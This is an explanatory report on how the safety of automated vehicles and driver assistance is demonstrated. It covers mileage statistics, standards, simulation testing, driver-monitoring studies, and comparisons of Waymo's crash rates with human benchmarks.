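The strictest ISO 26262 hardware target allows one breach in 100 million hours, which is 3 billion miles at an average speed of 30 mph. Human drivers cause a death about every 91 million miles, so the target looks 33 times stricter. At 60 mph, it would look 66 times stricter with the same hardware.

The target covers only hardware faults, so this is not a safety factor of 33. If a car kills a pedestrian because its network failed to recognise them while every chip was working, the death counts towards the death rate but not the hardware target.

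The hardware target also applies to each safety requirement separately. If a car had 20 requirements and only just met the target for each, it would breach one about every 150 million miles. Many breaches would harm nobody, because the car might be stationary or the road empty. Whether a car meets the hardware target therefore doesn't determine whether it would kill more or fewer people than human drivers do.

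### Counting events that happen more often

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can test its rates of them over far fewer miles. According to Kalra and Paddock, a fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles, and the rate of reported crashes with 1.6 million crash-free miles. Real fleets do have crashes, and showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes, again with an 80% chance of success. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to show. Waymo reported statistically significant results for Atlanta after 5.4 million miles, with 86% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. At the human death rate, a fleet would expect only 0.06 deaths over that distance, so having no deaths would have shown almost nothing.

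A claim about deaths based on such counts assumes that crashes lead to deaths as often as they do for human drivers. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list post from the safety consultancy Adelard, defends counting crashes by arguing that driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags. That is reasonable for the people inside, but seat belts and air bags don't protect pedestrians, and automated cars may have different kinds of crashes than human drivers do. In the RAND figures, there is one death for every 174 reported crashes. If an automated fleet crashed half as often but had one death for every 50 crashes, it would kill 74% more people per mile than human drivers.

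Near misses are more common still. Engineers can measure how closely cars pass other road users and estimate from the closest passes how often the distance would shrink to zero. This assumes that a crash is a near miss in which the distance happened to reach zero. A car that never detects a cyclist may pass a few centimetres away and record nothing unusual, so engineers have to measure the distance with equipment that can detect what the car misses.

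It is also hard to tell which events were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Four wrong decisions out of 50,000 would be much less worrying if they were unnecessary stops than if they were failures to stop. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log doesn't record the type of error, even an analyst who tries to interpret it cautiously can become dangerously overconfident.

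### Breaking the risk into parts

ISO 21448, the industry standard for hazards that occur without a fault, contains the same zero-event formula and allows engineers to make the acceptable rate stricter with a safety factor greater than 1 (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviews ten ways to reduce the test driving.

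One way to reduce the test miles needed is to work backwards from the harm to the behaviour that causes it. Suppose an automatic braking system may cause at most one death per billion miles through false stops (braking for no reason). Testing this directly would take 3 billion miles without a death. Now suppose another car is close behind in a tenth of false stops, its driver fails to avoid a collision in a tenth of those cases, and one collision in 100 is fatal. Then one false stop in 10,000 kills someone, so the system may make at most one false stop every 100,000 miles. Engineers can test that limit with 300,000 miles free of false stops.

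This greatly reduces the number of miles needed, but the result depends on the three fractions being right. If each is actually twice as high as assumed, the risk is eight times what the engineers calculated, and the 300,000 miles of driving would not reveal the error. Driver assistance and automated driving can also change the fractions, because the software affects how close other cars are and how fast everyone is going.

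Engineers can also test redundant sensors separately if the sensors fail independently, or choose routes where dangerous situations are common. To convert results from those routes into a normal rate, they must know how much more common the situations are there than in ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues found some weakness in every method and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft international standard that suggests about as much test driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. If engineers derived the distance for higher levels in the usual way, it would be too long to drive.

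### Giving credit for a good design

The zero-death test doesn't account for how carefully a car was designed, but Bayesian statistics can. The engineer starts with a probability that the car is safe, based on evidence from before the road test, and updates it as the car accumulates miles.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does this for a company that aims to make its cars 100 times as safe as human drivers. If evidence from before the road test justifies 90% confidence that the company has succeeded, the odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues assume the worst about the remaining 10%, which is that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, so the danger is hard to detect. A car that met the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without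 a death, while a car that is only just too dangerous has a 47% chance. Driving that far without a death slightly more than doubles the odds, to about 19 to 1.

The requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. Koopman's factor of 100 is therefore useful in practice, because a design target too strict to prove by driving can still reduce the driving needed to prove a less strict one. But if initial confidence in the design is only 10%, the same method requires 476 million miles, more than the RAND formula does.

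A single death would raise the requirement under the same formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the ordinary test that allows one death needs only 435 million. The requirement rises so much because the method allows for the possibility that a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with one death in a quadrillion miles, so any death strongly suggests that the company missed its goal.

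The argument therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved safe, and relying on simple safety monitors that engineers can verify by conventional means. But few earlier systems that use learned driving software have long enough records. The company also has an interest in a high starting figure, so an independent assessor would have to set or at least approve it.

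### After a software update

On a strict view, a company must start counting miles again after every software update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence for a reliability claim has to come from the software version the claim is about, and acknowledges that frequent updates could make the testing infeasible. It considers models that predict a new version's reliability from the trend across earlier versions, but concludes that each version still needs some driving on real roads, because an update can make the software worse.

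Zhao and colleagues worked out a compromise. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The miles that the new version needs for the same claim depend on how sure the assessor is that it is no more dangerous than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Death-free miles the new version needs |
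|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If engineers put the chance that the new version is worse than the old one at one in a hundred, RAND's 100 test cars would need to drive for about ten months. At one in five, they would need almost eight years. That is more driving than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch, because the old version started with 90% confidence that its design had met the goal of 100 times safer, while the new one starts with only 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old one. If the engineers repeated their design analysis for the new version, they could start with 90% confidence in that goal again and would need the same 69 million miles.

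Even a billion more clean miles by the old version also couldn't rule out a fault that the change introduced. In the calculation with 80% confidence, a very long record for the old version increases the number of miles the new one needs.

A change in driving conditions raises the same difficulty. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the practice of either keeping or discarding all the old evidence. In their example, a car with unchanged software has driven through autumn and winter in a city and now faces spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. They take this as grounds for 90% confidence that the risk won't rise. Even with this favourable change, a thousand old scenarios without a failure count for only about as much as 120 new ones. They leave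 software updates to future work.

The credit a new version gets for old miles should depend on what the company has changed. Engineers can often show that correcting one street on a map won't affect driving anywhere else. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining, so 99% confidence that the new version is no worse would need strong evidence, such as a comparison of both versions' choices in thousands of recorded situations.

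### What a safety-factor standard would have to fix

A law whose only standard was "ten times safer than a human driver" would leave most of the decisions to the company. The table below shows how each decision affects the zero-death test. Unless otherwise noted, each row counts deaths, compares the system with the average American driver and uses 95% confidence.

| What the standard must fix | Effect on the miles required |
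|---|---|
| The harm counted | 275 million for deaths, 3.9 million for reported injuries |
| The comparison driver | 550 million if sober drivers in newer cars have half the average death rate |
| The conditions | About 1.4 billion on roads with a fifth of the average death rate |
| The confidence level | 64 million at 50%, 422 million at 99% |
| The multiple | 2.75 billion for a factor of 10, 27.5 billion for 100 |
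| Protection for particular groups | About 1.6 billion for pedestrian deaths alone |
| The rule after a software change | Anything from no new miles to a complete restart |

Several of these choices can cancel out a large safety factor. If a car stays on roads where the death rate is a fifth of the average, being ten times safer than the average driver makes it only twice as safe as the people who already drive there. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses the 50% confidence level for components. At that level, a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass half the time.

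The figure for pedestrians is high because they were only about 18% of the 42,721 people who died on American roads in 2022. A separate limit for cyclists would take even longer to prove. For small groups, a standard would have to rely on injury data or on tests of particular behaviour, such as stopping at crossings.

The standard would also have to state whether the multiple is a design target or a result that the company must prove. A sensible standard would set a high target in the safety case, which an independent assessor reviews, and require the company to demonstrate a lower multiple on the road. Requiring road proof of a factor of 10 before launch would in practice ban new systems, but a factor of 10 based only on the company's own estimate wouldn't protect anyone. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles already include a numerical criterion.

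Because a company can't collect hundreds of millions of miles before it has customers, the proof might have to come in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier research on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a fleet starts small and each period of safe driving justifies making it somewhat larger. The zero-death formula gives a rough idea of the risk. After n miles without a death, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, so the next n miles should cause fewer than three deaths on average. A fleet that begins with one million miles would need to double its total about eight times to reach 275 million.

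Three deaths at each stage would be far too many to accept, and the formula can't rule them out. One million miles without a death is compatible with a death rate more than 250 times that of human drivers. Evidence that the cars are safer than that has to come from something other than mileage.

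## Simulation, track tests and experiments with human drivers

In a simulator, driving software can face more dangerous situations in a day than a small test fleet would meet in years, and its mistakes hurt nobody. Testing on a closed track is slower but uses a real car. For driver assistance, developers also need to know what the driver will do, which researchers study with volunteers.

### From traffic to test cases

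Scenario-based testing divides driving into short situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, and tests the system in each one. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how to carry out a method that a United Nations working party is developing. The method combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after launch.

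Testers collect situations from crash records, recordings of everyday traffic and expert knowledge, then describe each one with a few numbers, called parameters. When another car cuts in, two parameters may be enough, the gap when it starts to move across and the difference in speed. If the gap is 10 metres and the other car is 5 metres per second slower, the car behind has to brake at 1.25 m/s² or harder to avoid a collision, even if it responds instantly. If the gap is 3 metres, it has to brake at more than 4 m/s².

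Next, the testers choose which combinations to run. If they choose in proportion to how often each combination occurs on the road, nearly every test will be easy. If they favour the dangerous ones, they find failures sooner but can't read a crash rate directly from the results. They run most tests in simulation and some on a track, partly to check the simulation.

Finally, they convert the results into road risk. For each situation, they multiply how often it occurs by the chance of a crash and by the harm a crash would do, then add up the products for all situations. If a car meets a hard cut-in once every 1,000 hours and crashes in one of every 500, hard cut-ins cause one crash every 500,000 hours.

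*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo checked its software on chosen scenarios and then ran large simulated deployments to measure the software's overall performance.

### Making rare dangers common

Ordinary traffic produces crashes almost as rarely in a simulator as on the road. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for the change. Suppose another driver cuts in recklessly once in 100,000 laps of a route. The testers make this happen once in 10 laps, 10,000 times as often, and count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 laps produce 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimate is 0.002 crashes per 1,000 laps, or two per million laps. Ordinary simulated traffic would take 500,000 laps on average to produce one such crash.

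Researchers applied rare-event methods to automated driving well before the methods became widely known. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) combined a search for failures with an estimate of how often they would occur. Most of these methods worked only for short scenes with few other vehicles. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) extended the idea to longer drives in heavy traffic.

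Researchers trained a neural network to decide when another car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary training failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and teaches the network nothing about crashes. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, the researchers removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected. In one experiment, this cut 99.3% of the time steps.

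On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in 310 runs among the trained traffic and once in 6.3 million among ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took 91,000 runs with the trained traffic, instead of 190 million with ordinary traffic. The researchers also drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks, among cars that existed only in its software. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each with ordinary traffic.

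Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the method gives the same average result as their simulation of ordinary traffic. If reckless cut-ins are ten times as common on real roads as in that simulation, the estimated risk from cut-ins is a tenth of the true risk, and running more tests won't correct the error.

Later work has tried to keep the tests closer to real driving. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 56,000 fifteen-second recordings of American drivers, 90 of which show crashes. It selects 118 recordings that include rare situations and, after weighting, resemble everyday driving. A system that scores 2.5 on these cases is rated 2.5 times as risky as human drivers. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes physical and virtual testing. When the surrounding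 traffic adapted to challenge the car, the frequency of events less than 2.5 seconds from a collision rose from 2.64% to 5.80%.

### A driving test for machines

In October 2026, a team led by University of Michigan researchers published a driving test that an outside examiner could give to any automated car without knowing how its software works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the test into two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence exam, with set situations at several levels of difficulty. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives whole laps in simulated traffic, with importance sampling used to make dangerous situations more frequent.

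For the exam, the team graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with what human drivers did in the same situation. Their cut-in cases draw on 11,701 recorded examples. A high-risk case requires harder braking than 99% of those drivers used. The team left out cases in which no driver could avoid a collision and cases so easy that the car hardly needs to react. The car attempts each case three times, and it fails that situation if it collides even once.

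In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulated copy of Mcity. The system passed in 6 of the 14 situations.

| Situation | Cases | Attempts ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle straying into the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
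| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Car turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Car merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Car turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |
| The six situations it passed | 286 | 0% |

In one of the situations the system passed, a pedestrian was on a crosswalk, and the system hit no one in 150 attempts. A test that included only crosswalks would have missed its worst failing.

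In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps. After weighting, it had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The laps also exposed faults nobody had planned to test for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one position, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. At an intersection, Autoware stopped at a green light for a car that was facing a red one, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

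These numbers don't describe commercial robotaxis, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as a system like Waymo's. The researchers also gave the software the exact position of everything around it instead of making it find objects with cameras and other sensors. Autoware's crashes therefore resulted from bad decisions, and any mistakes in detecting people would add to the risk.

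On the real track, the team tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. A dummy car turned left across its path, and a dummy child crossed the road outside a crosswalk. At about 20 mph, the Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. The team meant only to show that such a test is practical. Even if the ten cases had been drawn at random from one type of situation, a car that fails in a quarter of such cases would have had a 6% chance of passing all ten.

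The exam's 95% confidence level also depends on Liu and colleagues' assumptions that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that the easiest cases contain no hidden failures. Learned software can break both assumptions, since it can pass a hard test and still fail an easier one. Their paper cites a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving automated cars happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The lap test helps because it includes ordinary traffic as well as staged dangers.

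### What makes a simulation credible

A simulated crash rate depends on models of the sensors, the car and the other people on the road, any of which can be wrong. Engineers can check the car model by running the same case on a track and in the simulator, then comparing when the car brakes and where it stops. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, test results have value as evidence only if the developer also validates the tools, including the scenario database, the sampling method and the dummies on the track.

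Sensors are harder to simulate. Liu and colleagues could skip them because Autoware has a separate planning module that can be given the positions of surrounding objects directly. A network that turns camera images straight into steering has no such module, so the simulator has to produce realistic images. If simulated rain obscures the images less than real rain does, the network may drive better in the simulator than on the road.

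The other difficulty is simulating human behaviour. In the Michigan simulation, each driver has a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while, which leads to crashes. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. Some of this agreement is built in, because the team had adjusted the drivers' error rates until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. Predicting crashes in a town whose records weren't used in the adjustment would be a more demanding test. Real people may also react differently to an automated car, for example by running into the back of one that brakes unexpectedly.

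*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event methods for often relying on simplified models that can make the simulation less realistic. A simulated driver who swerves in a way no human would can cause a crash from which the developer learns little. Weighting reduces the problem by giving such a crash almost no influence on the estimated rate, provided the model assigns the swerve a probability near zero.

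### Missing situations and familiar tests

A situation that the simulation leaves out adds nothing to the estimated risk, and no weighting can correct for that. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the traffic and the shape of the road, and left weather to future work. Qian and colleagues excluded single-vehicle crashes, partly because their radar data had no other vehicle to measure and partly because human errors such as distraction cause most of these crashes. Their 118 cases are therefore unlikely to reveal a system that steers off an empty road.

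Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible situations "virtually infinite" and want to link scenario databases across Europe so that testers can search them all at once. Linking them would help testers account for local differences in roads and weather. But a database built from human driving can't contain problems that only automated cars cause, such as a whole fleet stopping at once when the mobile network fails.

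Another weakness of a fixed test is that manufacturers can tune their systems to it. *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (Automotive Fleet, November 2026) reported on four new cars with automatic emergency braking. The braking prevented collisions in standardised intersection tests, but three of the cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. This doesn't prove that the manufacturers had tuned the cars, because the extra test may have been harder. It does show that passing the standardised tests was a poor guide to how these cars would perform in a closely related one.

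Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System*, add that a single set of values may also be unfair, because different cases are difficult for different systems. Liu and colleagues vary the traffic at random on every lap, which makes it much harder to prepare for particular cases. Random variation is hard to reconcile with American law, which requires safety standards to be objective and has manufacturers certify their own cars. One possible solution is to publish the full range of situations and the pass mark but draw the actual cases at random. NHTSA will have to choose between fixed and random cases when it writes its planned tests of driving competence.

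### The driver as backup

All these tests examine the car, but the safety argument for driver assistance also relies on a person noticing the software's mistakes and correcting them in time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has studied how people behave in this role.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two studies, each a month long, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with the system on than off. In the group with the newest software, drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. The volunteers chose when to switch it on and may have done so on easier stretches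 of road, so the system may not explain the whole difference. But two of the three groups became more distracted over the month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports an earlier study of the same system, in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. This was before Tesla recalled Autopilot over driver attention, and the system monitored their attention only by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Roughly half came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

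Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Video showed that the drivers were becoming less attentive. Around each reminder, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel, so the fall in escalations alone would have wrongly suggested that they were paying more attention.

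On average, the drivers responded to a reminder within about three seconds, in which a car at 67 mph travels 90 metres. Drivers can nudge the wheel out of habit, so this response time doesn't show how quickly they could take over from failing software. To take over, they have to look up, understand the danger and choose between braking and steering. In an actual failure, there may also be no reminder, because the software hasn't detected its mistake.

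Many owners also trust these systems too much. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a survey of about 600 regular users of systems from Cadillac, Nissan and Tesla. Steering design may affect how involved drivers stay. In a survey of 1,260 owners, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that people whose cars let them make small steering corrections without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. They may act differently in practice.

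### Crash rates with partial automation

Distraction wouldn't matter much if the software prevented more crashes than the distraction caused. In July 2026, IIHS president David Harkey said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that partial automation can "have a positive safety benefit", though he still worried that it would encourage distraction. Two years earlier he had called it a convenience, like power windows and heated seats, and not a safety technology. The WTOP article mentions no new crash data that would explain the change.

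The earlier judgment came from crash records and insurance claims for BMW and Nissan vehicles. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those the vehicles' other safety features already prevented. The Nissans were Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, according to *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes*. These systems are now old, so the result doesn't show whether current software helps, but it is evidence against the assumption that a person and a machine driving together must be safer than the person alone.

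### Whether a bored supervisor is a fail-safe

A fail-safe device, such as a train's air brakes, works without anyone acting, so a human supervisor isn't one. A distracted driver tends to do nothing, which leaves the faulty software in control of the car.

The driver could still be a useful backup, like a second steering channel, if the driver's lapses didn't depend on the software's quality. The Volvo and Tesla studies give reason to doubt this, since people relaxed as they got used to a system that usually worked. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, leaving one uncaught mistake per million miles. If the company then makes the software ten times better, but the driver, who now sees a mistake only every 100,000 miles, catches just 90%, there is still one uncaught mistake per million miles.

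Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer can rate a hazard C1 for controllability only if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm. For driver assistance, the manufacturer should have to show this with people who have used the system for weeks, because alert volunteers on their first day would make the car look safer than it is.

Autopilot did have something closer to a fail-safe. If the driver ignored every warning, it slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. This protects against a crash when the driver has fallen asleep, but not when the driver glances at a phone just as the car steers towards something it hasn't recognised.

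### Cameras that watch the driver

Manufacturers mainly respond by pointing a camera at the driver. Cadillac's Super Cruise uses one to check whether the driver is looking at the road, and Tesla had added one to Autopilot by 2021. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone even if they nudge the wheel, the trick that Tesla's volunteers learned.

In 2024, IIHS engineers tested whether 14 partial automation systems could detect misuse. They covered the camera, obscured the driver's face, had the driver look down and, for hands-free systems, put a phone-sized block of foam in the driver's hands. None met every requirement, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, though Ford's came very close. The overall ratings also depended on factors such as alert types and the driver's part in lane changes. PropertyCasualty360's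 *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists one system, from Lexus, as acceptable, two as marginal and 11 as poor, including Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving. These ratings apply to the software of early 2024, and manufacturers may have improved it since.

There is some evidence that monitoring can work. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, concluded that escalating alerts are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards were needed to turn that change into real attention. Drivers also seem willing to accept cameras. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten owners said they kept Subaru's camera system on most or all of the time, and most believed it made them safer. This suggests that most owners would not switch the system off, but it doesn't show whether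 the system prevents crashes.

A camera can measure where a driver's eyes point, but a bored driver can look at the road without taking it in. NHTSA wants to test what National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) calls contextual monitoring. This tracks heart rate, how the car is handling and whether the driver glances at hazards, as well as gaze and head position.

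The agency plans to recruit 48 people for four ten-minute drives in a simulator, with either conventional or contextual monitoring. They will read numbers aloud from a tablet as a distraction, and in the last drive they will have to brake or otherwise act to avoid a collision. This should help show which kind of monitoring gets a distracted person to respond in time. But forty minutes is too short for people to develop the habits the Volvo and Tesla drivers picked up over a month.

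## What the records of deployed fleets show

Crash reports and mileage from cars in service show how the cars behaved in traffic, which simulations and track tests can only predict. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance on the same kinds of streets.

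| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury: vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury: one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Any injury: single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
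| Any injury: pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Any injury: cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Any injury: motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The ranges are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exactly known, so they account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. Waymo also presents the difference as 841 injury crashes avoided, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the company's conclusion that at least 841 people escaped injury. The 841 figure, unlike the count of 183 crashes, depends on an estimate of how many injury crashes human drivers would have had.

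### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic data from the counties where the robotaxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so they give more weight to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most. They can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

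Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report its own to the federal government. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This brings the human rate to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. The comparison for serious injuries doesn't include this correction.

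Waymo's own staff do this research, but they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage. An earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

### An independent count

In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS, the insurers' research institute, published their own comparison for 2021 to 2024, *Rise of the machines*. To account for unreported crashes, they read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than raising the human figure. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

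Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Waymo did 76% better than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% better in San Francisco, and slightly worse in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

The two studies use very different human benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. About a third of Waymo's figure is an allowance for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to dense central streets, since Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark by its own method and 76% fewer by the other. But a company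 with a smaller advantage could turn a bad result into a good one by changing the benchmark.

IIHS made the judgments in its study independently, but it relied on mileage from Waymo and crash descriptions written by companies. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model classify crashes from these descriptions. In 26 of them, the separately recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang thinks the model had picked up the operators' framing of the crashes.

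Jang used the recorded contact points to study rear-end crashes and found that automated cars hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Human-driven cars do each equally often. The automated cars could have been hit more often partly because they braked abruptly, although Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because there are fewer people to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. In Jang's data on driverless cars from several companies, someone was injured in 14% of crashes when the car was empty and 44% when it was occupied, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo's best reply is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that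 set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares expensive new cars with a human-driven fleet that includes old ones. They argue that the result mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

Research by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo counts liability claims made by other people against the car's insurer, so it doesn't depend on police reports. A first study, of 3.8 million miles, found that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. A second study, of 25.3 million miles, added a comparison with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo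 had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars. Against all human-driven cars the reductions were 88% and 92%, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

The claims studies still compare Waymo with drivers who may be drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for judging whether a city would have fewer crashes with Waymo, but, as Teoh and colleagues point out, a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

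### Whether Waymo's record says anything about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. (This is about twice the national death rate per mile, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, Waymo would have expected about one fatal crash in its 50 million miles in the study. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

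A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so no more than about three can have been fatal, apart from any cases for which Waymo is still waiting for a police report. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, but only one about 2% of the time. With such small numbers, the result can depend on how a single case is counted. In September 2025, according to *Data*, a Tucson news site's report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off.

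The estimate of six fatal crashes at the human rate may also be too high. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower streets are less deadly. Waymo's record is strong evidence of fewer serious injuries, but it makes fewer deaths only likely, not yet proven. At Waymo's current rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, another year would bring the expected number of fatal crashes to about ten. Four or fewer by then would be convincing evidence of fewer deaths, if the human benchmark suited Waymo's streets.

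### Why Tesla's figures are harder to read

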